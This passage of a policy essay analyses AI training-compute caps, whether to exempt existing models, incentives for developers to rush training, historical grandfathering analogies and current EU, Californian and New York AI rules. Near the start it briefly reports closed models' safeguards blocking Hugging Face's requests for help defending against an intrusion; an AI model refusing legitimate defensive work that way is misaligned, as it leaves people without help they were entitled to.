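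Large American companies use Chinese models too. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, that DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi, and that the coding company Cursor built one of its own models on a version of Kimi. A company that lost access to Claude or GPT-6 Astra could switch to a Chinese model within weeks.

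The move would have mixed effects on safety. Users would get less capable models than the ones they lost, but they would also leave services where a company can refuse requests and report suspicious customers. Refusals can also do harm. @IT recounts that when attackers broke into Hugging Face, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the company's requests for help, so it used GLM for its defence instead.

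The protection gained by withdrawing closed models depends on whether developers can keep training new open ones. If they can, and open models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, an open model could match the hacking ability of today's best closed models by the summer of 2027. If a cap stops all developers, including Chinese ones, open models would not catch up with today's closed ones. Withdrawing the closed models would then prevent most people from using the last six or seven months of progress in hacking for as long as the cap lasted.

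China's participation therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones. An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argues that Chinese developers would not simply overtake American ones if the United States slowed down alone. It puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American models, such as by distilling them. Withdrawing the American models would remove some of that help but would not affect what Chinese developers had already learned or the weights they had already published.

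ChinaTalk expects American AI companies to lose revenue if they slow down but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese developers. Customers can pay an American company to run a Chinese model on American servers, and Ergo gives them a domestic alternative. An American official might still worry about depending on Chinese developers for future models, or about hidden flaws in the ones already released.

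The United States has so far not banned Chinese open-weight models. Officials considered putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a government licence, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). After the White House hinted at a ban in July, 235 companies signed a letter against restrictions on open models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by mid-October the government had not listed any of the companies and was relying on narrower measures such as bans on official purchases. In November, officials were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The government will probably find it harder to ban all open models, including Amazon's, if it won't ban Chinese models that it sees as a rival's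 products.

The strongest American models are closed, while many of the strongest Chinese ones already have public weights. A treaty that required withdrawing only closed models would therefore hurt the United States much more than China, and American negotiators would have good reason to refuse it. A treaty that covered both kinds would appear fairer, but inspectors could fully enforce it only against closed models. It would also give developers a reason to publish their weights before it took effect.

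A government could reduce the imbalance by using the best open models as a baseline. It would exempt any closed model that tests showed to be no more dangerous than an open model already available to download, and consider withdrawing only the rest. By Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability, the rest would be roughly the closed models that had advanced the frontier in the previous six or seven months. Testers would have to compare the models without their safeguards, since anyone who downloads an open model can remove them.

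## Training runs rushed before a cap takes effect

A developer who expects governments to exempt existing models has a reason to train one more before the cap takes effect. It will hurry if

p × V > C

Here *p* is the chance that the model will be exempt, and *V* is how much more it would be worth than the best model the developer could train under the cap. *C* is the cost of hurrying, which includes extra chips, skipped testing and the risk of spending a training budget on a model that governments then withdraw. If governments might not adopt the cap, the developer also has to multiply the left side by the chance that they will, because without a cap it could train the model later at its own pace.

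Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, derived a similar inequality for American landowners, who may lose the right to cut their trees if an endangered species moves in. An owner cuts early if the probability of a restriction, times the income it would take away, exceeds the cost of cutting before the best time. They cite estimates that protecting one colony of woodpeckers costs an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. At a 10% chance of restriction, an owner would accept a loss from cutting early of up to $3,000 under the low estimate or $20,000 under the high one.

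The table applies the inequality to three treatments of old models, using invented figures. Suppose hurrying costs $1 billion.

| Treatment | Chance of keeping the model (p) | Value if kept (V) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | 80% | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| Custody for restricted use | 80% | $1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Deletion | 5% | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |

The developer would rush training only to get a full exemption. The 5% in the last row is the chance that a government orders deletion and then backs down. A freeze like the one in MIRI's draft would be close to a full exemption, since the developer could keep selling the model. It would also give the developer a reason to finish as much post-training as possible before the cap takes effect.

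Custody's effect on the incentive to rush is harder to predict. A company might get little from a sealed model, but a government that wanted one in reserve for its own defence could value it highly, as could a developer that expected the cap to rise in five years and its model to be returned. Deletion should remove nearly all the incentive to rush if everyone complies. But inspectors cannot rule out hidden copies, so a model would still have some value to a developer or government willing to cheat.

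### How large a rushed run could be

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) equates five H100 chips with 5,000 trillion operations a second, or 10¹⁵ for each chip. A developer that ran 500,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of that speed for six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, would reach

500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10⁷ ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about six times the estimate for Grok 4 and three times the highest of the four strict caps that Koopmanschap and Barten list. The same cluster would pass 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days, 10²⁵ in 14 hours and 10²⁴ in 83 minutes, so a developer with a few days' notice could finish a run above either of the two lower caps before that cap took effect.

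Six months is long for a training run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that at current growth rates, a run longer than about 4.5 months loses to a shorter one that starts later. Each year, computation per dollar grows 1.37 times, algorithmic efficiency 3 times and spending on the largest runs 3.5 times. The estimate matches this calculation:

1 ÷ ln(1.37 × 3 × 3.5) ≈ 0.375 years

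A run of 4.5 months on the same cluster would still reach about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But a developer that already had its chips could gain only better algorithms by waiting. If only the factor of 3 from better algorithms counts, the limit on run length rises to about 11 months, so a six-month run that ended just before the deadline would make sense.

With enough notice, the developer could also add chips. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one would take 12 months. Treaties often take longer than that to negotiate and ratify.

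A stricter cap makes a rushed model more valuable, because rivals need longer to catch up. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, developers limited to 10²⁷ FLOP would match a model trained with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about a year, while those limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would need more than seven years. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* calculated how many past innovations researchers could have developed under various caps, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The research restrictions that Scher and colleagues proposed would, if they worked, prolong the advantage of anyone who had rushed.

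### The rush before a withdrawal

A developer that expects to have to withdraw its model has less reason to train a new one, but it may hurry to do other things, such as publish the existing model's weights. Normally a company that publishes weights loses sales it could have made by keeping them private. If sales must stop next month anyway, it loses at most a month's revenue. Profit is a weak motive for publishing, since the company could not legally sell the model afterwards, but it might still want to preserve the model, help customers who have their own chips, or make the withdrawal order pointless. Even one developer publishing its weights would do permanent damage.

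A developer could also respond by making withdrawal of its model more disruptive. In the table, deletion gives the developer an expected gain of $0.5 billion. If customers' dependence on the model raised the chance of the government backing down from 5% to 20%, the expected gain would be $2 billion and hurrying would be profitable again. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett warns that the drawbacks of restraint will become more noticeable as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to depend on AI, and that AI companies will probably lobby against restraint. A developer could speed up this dependence by offering low prices and long contracts, especially to hospitals and government agencies.

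The developer could also distil its best model into smaller ones while it was still allowed to run it. Pistillo and Villalobos list distillation among the techniques that make a model more capable while saving training computation, so a student trained within the cap could be better than a model trained from scratch with the same computation. If the cap counted only the student's own training, the student would be legal without an exemption. Rules on distillation that applied only to later training would not cover students that had already been trained.

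Barnett expects that some governments could also stockpile chips before a ban to keep some AI capacity outside the monitoring. Neither an exemption nor a withdrawal order would remove the incentive to stockpile, since unmonitored chips could run a secret copy of an old model or train a new one.

### What people did before other bans

Lueck and Michael tested their inequality on the red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird that nests in old pine trees. Under federal guidelines from 1985, a North Carolina landowner with a colony had to protect 60 to 300 acres for it. An owner without a colony could cut trees freely and, by doing so, keep woodpeckers from ever moving in.

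Lueck and Michael used surveys of 1,199 private forest plots, taken in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90, and counted the colonies near each plot as a measure of the risk of restriction. They controlled for the age and type of the trees, the value of the timber, the productivity of the land and the kind of owner. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being cut between the surveys if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171. Owners in areas with many colonies cut their trees up to 3.3 years earlier on average than owners in areas with few. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably made large changes while most made none. They estimate that the extra cutting destroyed enough habitat for 25 to 76 colonies.

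Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut. However, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of this in data from the 1990s. In 1992 the government drafted rules that roughly halved the area an owner had to protect. In 1995 it began promising no further restrictions to owners who protected their existing woodpeckers. Both changes reduced what an owner stood to lose, which may explain the difference.

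Cutting trees early also cost these owners little, since pine grown only for timber is ready after 30 to 35 years. A frontier training run costs far more, though a successful model could also earn far more. Lueck and Michael also mention a faster response. In 1999, after North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they usually did in a year.

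The American ban on assault weapons is a closer parallel, because it exempted guns made before it took effect on 13 September 1994. In *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban*, Roth and Koper (1999) estimated that manufacturers made about 204,000 guns in 1994 across five types of assault weapon and their legal substitutes, up from an average of 91,000 a year between 1989 and 1993. Production of two brands of pistol that the law did not ban fell by 35%, so a general boom in gun sales does not explain the increase.

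Gun manufacturers may have produced too many guns before the ban. Prices of AR-15 rifles at least doubled in the year before it, then fell back to about their 1992 level, partly because there were so many exempt guns. AI developers could also find that an exempt model was worth less than they had hoped because all their rivals had trained one. The drafters of a cap would still have a larger number of dangerous models to deal with. Criminals used fewer assault weapons in the short term, apparently because dealers and collectors were holding most of the new ones, but an AI developer would have no reason to leave its new model unused.

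Governments rushed to test nuclear weapons before the moratorium of 1958. On 22 August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks with the Soviet Union and Britain were due to start. Between 12 September and 30 October, the United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada, more than the 32 it had held in all of 1957. Its total for 1958 was 77, but that exaggerates the effect of the announcement, since the United States had already held a series of 35 tests that began in April. The Soviet total rose from 16 in 1957 to 34 in 1958.

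No government has yet adopted a training cap, so AI developers have not faced a deadline for training models above one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that the EU's AI Act may not apply to models already on the market before August 2025, which gave developers some reason to release models sooner. Release dates alone cannot show whether anyone hurried, since companies were already releasing new models often. Internal schedules or emails would be better evidence. Even if nobody rushed, that would be only weak evidence of how developers would act before a cap, because the Act's duties burden a developer much less than losing the right to train a model would.

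### A cut-off date in the past

The simplest remedy is to exempt only models that existed before anyone knew there would be an exemption. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature 18 months later, on 1 July 1968, so no country could qualify by rushing to test a device. India, which first tested one in 1974, could have joined only as a country without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty with a cutoff date in the past would bring *p* close to zero for every later model, however valuable.

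The drawback is that the date would also exclude models that developers trained before they knew about it. For example, a treaty that exempted only models released before 1 January 2026 would not exempt GPT-6 Astra or any version of Claude Mythos. It would then require developers to withdraw their newest models, with the costs and incentives that a withdrawal order creates. The nuclear treaty avoided this problem because all five countries that had tested a bomb had done so by 1964, before its cutoff date.

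Governments could instead use the day they announced the talks as the cutoff. That would spare existing models, but developers who heard about the plan early could still rush training runs. Officials would have to keep the date secret until the announcement, which is hard when several governments and their advisers are involved.

Governments would also have to stick to the date. During the talks, developers would train new models and sign up customers for them, and negotiators would come under pressure to add those models to the list, just as Japan pressed other countries to let it keep the battleship *Mutsu*. A developer that expected negotiators to give in would have a reason to rush despite the date. There would also be disputes about evidence, because a release date is public but only the developer may know when it finished training an internal model.

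### A registry of existing models

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry of AI chips to make large-scale computing traceable. A registry of models could record which ones existed on a given date. Developers could submit a hash, a short code calculated from the file of model weights, instead of handing over the weights themselves. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash. An inspector could later recalculate the hash from the developer's file to confirm that it was the registered model.

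A government could require developers to register their models every month, even before deciding whether to adopt a cap. A later treaty could then use any month since registration began as its cut-off date, because the records would already exist.

But a hash proves only that a file existed, not how much computation went into the model or what the model can do. A developer could register hundreds of intermediate versions and later claim an exemption for whichever turned out best. It could also keep a model off the registry and run it in secret. Even a small, harmless change, such as compressing a registered model, would produce a different hash, so inspectors would need to compare the copy's answers with the original's to show that the two were related. And if the registry stayed open until the treaty took effect, developers would have a reason to rush their training runs to finish before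 it closed.

### A standstill during the talks

Governments could agree to stop all training above the proposed cap until they had finished negotiating. Unlike a cut-off date, this would prevent new runs, so companies would have no new models to defend later. The pause would need to start on the day of the announcement, because even a week's delay would let the cluster of 500,000 chips train a model with about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over 100 times MIRI's cap. Governments would also have to decide what to do about runs already under way and the intermediate versions saved from them.

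Enforcement would be difficult at this stage because the treaty's inspectors would not be in place. Satellites can find a data centre of that size, but their images cannot show whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. Each government would have to rely on its own intelligence and on honest reporting by the other side's companies.

A standstill on training would also leave developers free to collect data, write code and build data centres. If the talks failed, developers could start larger runs than before. The nuclear moratorium ended similarly when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. A standstill that also covered chip deliveries would limit these preparations, but companies would lose more money and have more reason to oppose it.

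### The duties of countries that have signed

Months or years can pass between the signing of a treaty and its entry into force. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a country that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A government that signed a compute cap and then sponsored a huge training run would probably breach this obligation.

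The duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention starts only at signature, so it would not prevent a rush during the talks. A government can also end the duty by making clear that it does not intend to join the treaty, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, although it accepts much of it as customary law. Article 18 binds only governments, so a company could keep training unless its own country's law stopped it.

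Exempting every model trained before the treaty took effect would weaken the duty further, because a government could argue that an early run was within the treaty's terms and did not defeat its purpose. The drafters could avoid that argument by setting the exemption's cut-off date no later than the day of signature. They could also write a standstill into the text and have the signatories apply it provisionally from signature, which Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows. Each government would still need the power under its own law to stop its companies, preferably before it signed.

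## How exempting old assets has worked in environmental and safety law

An exemption would continue to affect developers after the cap took effect, because they could keep an old model but not replace it with a larger one. Lawmakers have often done something similar by setting stricter rules for new power plants, cars, chemicals or guns than for old ones. In *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, Stavins (2005) reviewed American pollution rules of this kind and concluded that they delay the replacement of old equipment, make it more expensive to cut pollution and sometimes increase pollution for a while.

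Lawmakers still have reasons to exempt old plants. Adding pollution controls to a new plant usually costs less than fitting them to an old one, and it seems unfair to change the rules after someone has built a plant. Existing owners can also organise against a rule, while future owners cannot. Stavins adds that companies often support strict rules for new plants because such rules keep competitors out.

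### Why owners keep old equipment longer

The economics can be shown with a simplified version of the model Stavins uses. Suppose a plant costs *M* to build and earns the same income every year, while its maintenance bill starts at zero and rises by *c* each year. The owner closes the plant when maintenance costs more than the plant earns. Competition keeps prices at the level where a new plant just pays for itself over its life. If we ignore interest, that life is

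T = √(2M/c)

Suppose a plant costs $800 million to build, its maintenance costs rise by $1 million a year, and it would run for 40 years. A new rule then requires controls that add $168 million to the cost of new plants only. Nobody will build one until electricity prices have risen enough to cover the extra cost. Old plants also earn the higher price, without having paid for the controls, so their owners run them for 44 years.

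Keeping old equipment longer increases pollution if the replacements would have been cleaner even without the rule. In 1982, the economist Howard Gruenspecht looked for this effect in the American emission standards for new cars that took effect in 1981. According to Stavins, he estimated that the standards reduced new car sales by 2% to 5% over five years. He estimated that, as a result, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2% higher. In the same estimates, nitrogen oxides fell from the start, all three pollutants were lower after six years, and hydrocarbons were 15% lower by 1990.

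The increase was small and temporary because cars wear out fairly quickly. Stavins expects the problem to last much longer with power plants and buildings.

### Coal plants under the Clean Air Act

In 1977 Congress created New Source Review, a permit system under the Clean Air Act. Companies that built large coal plants had to install the best available pollution controls, which in practice meant scrubbers to remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites an official estimate of $25 million to $150 million to fit a scrubber to a 100-megawatt boiler. Existing plants were exempt unless their owners modified them.

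Congress expected the exemption to become irrelevant as old plants closed, normally after about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker thought that most of the 200 or so coal plants then over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

An owner lost the exemption by making a physical or operational change that significantly increased emissions, which for sulphur dioxide meant 40 tons a year. Routine maintenance didn't count. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air* (2003) describes how utilities used this exception to refurbish ageing plants. In the early 1980s it became technically possible to do this in a way that kept a plant efficient. Utilities spread the work over many years to fit it into their maintenance schedules, and the professional literature replaced the term "life extension" with names such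 as "asset management". The government sued several utilities in 1999, arguing that they had modified their plants. The utilities replied that the work was routine because the whole industry did it.

In 2010, generating units dating from 1978 or earlier produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels but 75% of the sulphur dioxide, according to *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants*, a report by the congressional audit office, GAO. Fuel explains part of the difference, since nearly all the old units' electricity came from coal and many newer units burned gas. But only about 26% of the old coal units had sulphur controls, compared with 63% of the newer coal units.

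*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2022 draft, gives the best estimate of the exemption's own effect. After controlling for state rules on sulphur, it found that the exemption reduced a boiler's chance of closing in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a drop from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates stayed constant, half the boilers would close within 17 years without the exemption and within 43 years with it. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours (48 days) a year. The paper put the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. The draft had put it at up to $65 billion, so the damage estimate is much less certain than the finding that exempt boilers stayed open longer.

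Other countries show a similar pattern. In *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues studied generating units in 31 countries between 1962 and 2012. According to Bialek and colleagues' summary, plants closed significantly later where the rules for old and new ones differed more. The evidence on emissions is more mixed. Stavins describes one study which found that environmental rules increased the age of American plants by more than 22%, but that age mostly had no significant effect on emissions.

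Stricter enforcement did not solve the problem. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, found that it led companies to invest less in exempt plants at risk of losing their status, with no discernible effect on emissions. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, criticise the Bush administration for relaxing the rule so that owners could modernise more without losing their exemption. They accept that this encouraged some useful improvements, but argue that it discouraged others and gave owners more reason to keep old plants open.

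The limit on further training in the draft by Scher and colleagues would work much like the rule on modifications. Developers could split a large improvement into several small runs, as utilities split up their refurbishments. If inspectors responded by treating every update with suspicion, developers might stop making updates that fix safety problems. The draft has an advantage over New Source Review because inspectors can measure computation more objectively than they can decide what counts as routine.

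### Chemicals and machine guns

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep selling about 62,000 chemicals already on the market without a safety review. Companies had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical. The EPA could restrict an old chemical only if it showed that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk and chose the least burdensome remedy.

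This burden of proof made the exemption very hard to end. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos. Two years later a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not properly considered milder measures. By 2016 the EPA had used its power over existing chemicals to restrict only five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

That year, Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement from the law and ordered the EPA to review existing chemicals by priority, with at least 20 reviews of high-priority chemicals under way at a time. Each may take three and a half years. At that minimum pace, the agency would need about 7,000 years to review the roughly 40,000 chemicals in active use, though most of them may not need a full review. In 2024, it did ban the last type of asbestos still imported into the United States.

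An AI regulator would have far fewer cases. Even under MIRI's strict cap, an agency could probably test every existing model above the cap within a few years. The agency would still be at a disadvantage if it had to prove that each model was dangerous, because the developer would have most of the evidence.

American law exempts older machine guns from a ban but strictly controls their sale. In May 1986 Congress barred civilians from acquiring machine guns, except those already legally owned. About 176,000 exempt guns remain on a federal register. An owner can sell one only with federal approval, after a background check on the buyer and payment of a $200 tax.

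Because no one can add to the supply, a military-style rifle that cost around $1,000 before the ban can now sell for more than $20,000, which gives owners a strong reason to repair old guns rather than scrap them. Criminals very rarely use registered machine guns and more often convert ordinary guns illegally. The exemption has kept the registered guns in circulation for 40 years but seems to have done little harm, because the government knows where they are and approves each sale.

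Open-weight models could not meet those conditions, because nobody knows who has copies. A closed model kept on its developer's servers could, and a government could require the developer to get approval before transferring the weights. However, a developer can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow, whereas only one person can fire a machine gun at a time.

### When an exemption makes sense

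Shavell (2007), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, argues that exemptions are sometimes right because people have already spent money to comply with the old rule. They would have to spend more to switch, and society would gain only the added benefit of the new precaution over the old one.

Suppose a factory without a filter does $10 million of harm. An old type of filter reduces that to $2 million and a new type to $1 million. Each costs $3 million. A new factory should install the new filter, which prevents $9 million of harm. A factory that already has the old filter should keep it, since replacing it would cost $3 million and prevent only another $1 million of harm.

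This argument justifies an exemption only if the old precaution already prevents most of the harm. It was weak for the many coal plants that had no scrubber in 1977. For AI, it supports exempting a model with effective safeguards and little remaining danger, especially if many people rely on it, but the fact that the developer trained the model legally is not enough. The case for an exemption would weaken if someone found an easy way around the model's safeguards, because withdrawing it would then prevent more harm, while the losses from withdrawal might stay the same.

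Louis Kaplow made the main argument against exemptions in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He thought a company should consider the risk that the government might ban its product before building a factory, just as it should consider the risk that customers might stop wanting it. An exemption works like free insurance, so companies invest as if the law would never change. He made the same objection to compensation.

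For example, suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and would earn $1.5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that governments will later decide such models are too dangerous to use. Without an exemption for existing models, the developer expects to earn $750 million, less than the training cost, and does not train the model. With an exemption, it expects the full $1.5 billion and trains it. The exemption encourages training years before any rush to beat a deadline, because the developer needs only to suspect that a law may come.

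Kaplow's argument is weaker if nobody could have foreseen the law, but that is hard to claim for recent models. Yudkowsky and Miotti both publicly called for ceilings on training computation in 2023, and AI companies have warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. A developer might reply that it could not have known where governments would set the cap, and that fear of losing any product at any time would discourage useful as well as dangerous investment. A limited exemption would address some of that concern. Nash and Revesz conclude that fairness does not justify exemptions without significant limits.

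### How long an exempt model would last

Without a cap on new models, an exemption for old ones would hardly matter after a few years. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 less than two years after releasing it, and open models usually match the best closed ones within months. Model weights don't wear out, but an old model loses customers to better ones, and in the formula for a plant's life this lost income has the same effect as rising maintenance costs. If income fell a quarter as fast, the model would last twice as long.

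A cap would slow that loss by preventing developers from training larger successors. The newest exempt models would stay near the frontier, and their owners would have little reason to retire them. These models would compete mainly with each other and with new models trained within the cap. At the past rate of algorithmic progress, new models within MIRI's cap would match GPT-4 in about 2.7 years, but Grok 4 would stay ahead for about twice as long, or longer if limits on research slowed that progress.

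Delaying the replacement of a coal plant was harmful because the new plant would have been cleaner. The drafters of a compute cap, however, want to delay new models because they expect larger ones to be more dangerous. Keeping Grok 4 in use for another ten years could therefore be a success for the treaty if the alternative was a model too powerful to control. The old pollution rules show that exempt models would probably stay in use for a long time, but not that exempting them would make AI more dangerous overall.

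It could do so where a newer model would be safer, as Mythos 5.2 appeared to be in Anthropic's tests. Even if a developer could train a safer model within the cap, customers might prefer the exempt one because it was more capable.

Stavins warns that exemptions do more damage when equipment pollutes more as it ages. An old AI model can also become more dangerous, even though its weights stay the same, because users may learn to get more out of it or use it more. An exempt boiler can run for at most 8,760 hours a year, but a developer can serve an exempt model to more customers by adding chips.

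### Expiry dates and tightening conditions

One remedy is to end the exemption on a fixed date. American cities have long done this with businesses that break a new zoning rule. Los Angeles gave commercial businesses in residential zones five years to leave, and a California appeals court upheld this in 1954 in *City of Los Angeles v. Gage*. Courts in some states reject such grace periods altogether, but courts that allow them usually ask whether the owner has had a reasonable time to recover the investment. By that standard, the owner of an AI model might need only two or three years, since developers have usually replaced their models that quickly.

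Adding an expiry date later is much harder. *Billboards and Big Utilities* recounts that Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill in 1998 to make the exempt power plants meet New Source Review standards within ten years, but Congress did not pass it. Even a date in the original agreement might be postponed, as happened repeatedly when the World Health Assembly set dates for destroying the smallpox virus. Under a cap, the exempt models would still be among the best available when their exemptions expired, so their owners and users would press hard for an extension.

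The alternative is to let old models stay but gradually tighten the conditions on them. Congress did this for power plants in 1990, when it put old and new ones under a shared limit on sulphur dioxide. Each plant needed an allowance for every ton it emitted, and owners could trade allowances. The Congressional Research Service found that the programme had nearly full compliance and cut emissions more in its first year, 1995, than New Source Review had in 20 years. The draft by Bialek and colleagues found that the exemption had less effect where states set their own strict sulphur rules.

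For AI, governments could set a shared limit on the computation used to run exempt models and reduce it each year. If the limit fell by a quarter annually, less than 24% of it would be left after five years. Developers would then save their old models for the most valuable uses and move other customers to models trained within the cap. But the limit would do little to prevent a single cyberattack, so governments could also make old models pass stricter safety tests each year.

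Tightening an exemption's conditions in steps causes less disruption than ending it suddenly, but each step gives owners another chance to object. The chemicals law also shows how long an exemption can last when the regulator has to prove its case before acting. A treaty could avoid this by letting each exemption lapse after a year or two unless the developer showed that the model passed the current tests. An independent agency would have to decide on renewals, because if member states voted on them, China or the United States could block the renewal of the other's models simply to hurt a competitor.

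## How enacted AI laws treat existing models

Legislators have mostly given developers of models already on sale extra time to comply with new AI rules, or regulated an old model only once its developer changed it substantially. None of the EU, American or Chinese laws described here requires a company to withdraw a model solely because of how much compute was used to train it. Regulators have made companies delete models, but for misusing personal data.

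### The EU's transition periods

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Under *Article 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for any such model they placed on the market before 2 August 2025.

For most models, the developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must also test such a model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The 33 models that Epoch AI had identified above this threshold by mid-2025 would get the extra time if their developers had offered them in the EU.

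The cut-off depends on when a model reached the market, not when its developer trained it. A model trained in early 2025 but released that September gets no extra time. The FAQ counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as when a company needs the model to provide a service to others.

The Act is more lenient towards older high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It applies to them only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 either way.

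In July 2026 the EU amended these rules through the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Already on the market | Original rule | Since the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 | No change |
| High-risk systems for uses such as hiring | Exempt until redesigned, if released before 2 August 2026 | Cut-off moved to 2 December 2027 |
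| High-risk systems in products such as medical devices | Exempt until redesigned, if released before 2 August 2026 | Cut-off moved to 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities | Comply by 2 August 2030 | No change |
| Parts of the EU's large border and security databases, if in place before 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 | No change |
| Generators of synthetic text, images, audio or video released before 2 August 2026 | No extra time to mark their output as artificial | Comply by 2 December 2026 |

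The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Legislators postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The 16-month delay also enlarged the exemption, because a hiring system released during it would now count as an existing system.

The exemption for high-risk systems covers both units already sold and new units of the same design. A company that lawfully sold at least one unit before the cut-off can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

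The EU's outright bans apply to older systems too. The Omnibus added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider can still offer a general image generator if it has reasonable safeguards against such uses. If people get round those safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, though the Omnibus takes into account how the system was released, including whether it is open source. A compute treaty could similarly exempt old models from the cap while banning particular uses of them.

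### Retraining old models

Developers may find it hard to bring an old model into compliance if they no longer have full information about its training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore reduce developers' obligations for models released before August 2025. Developers need not retrain such a model, or make it unlearn material, if this is impossible for actions already taken, if information about the data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify these cases in the copyright policy and the summary of training data.

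This relief is conditional. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes it as covering cases where retraining is not feasible. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission expects developers to estimate, to within 30%, how much computation they used, by any method they choose. Estimates that outsiders can make from test scores are far less accurate.

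A developer can argue that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is not among the most advanced and should be exempt from the extra duties, but must provide the evidence. The Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for exemption, because it treats them as a way of managing the risk. A model like GPT-6 Astra would therefore stay in the stricter category however reliably it refused dangerous requests.

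Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to have a model recalled. Training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP does not by itself lead to a recall.

### State laws in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It applies to developers that have already trained such a model or started training one. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

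A developer must also publish a report before or when it releases a new model of this kind or a substantially modified version of an old one. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so it does not have to publish a report on the original version. It must still report critical safety incidents involving Grok 4 to the state, because that duty applies regardless of a model's release date.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, largely follows California's law. The stricter version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths, but the amendments removed that ban.

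### When a changed model counts as new

The value of an exemption depends on how much a developer can change an old model without losing the exemption. The European Commission is generous to the original developer because it treats everything the developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, including versions made after the first release.

DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August 2025, shows how much this allows. DeepSeek made it by training V3 on about 840 billion more tokens. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, so the extra training took about

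6 × 37 billion × 840 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP

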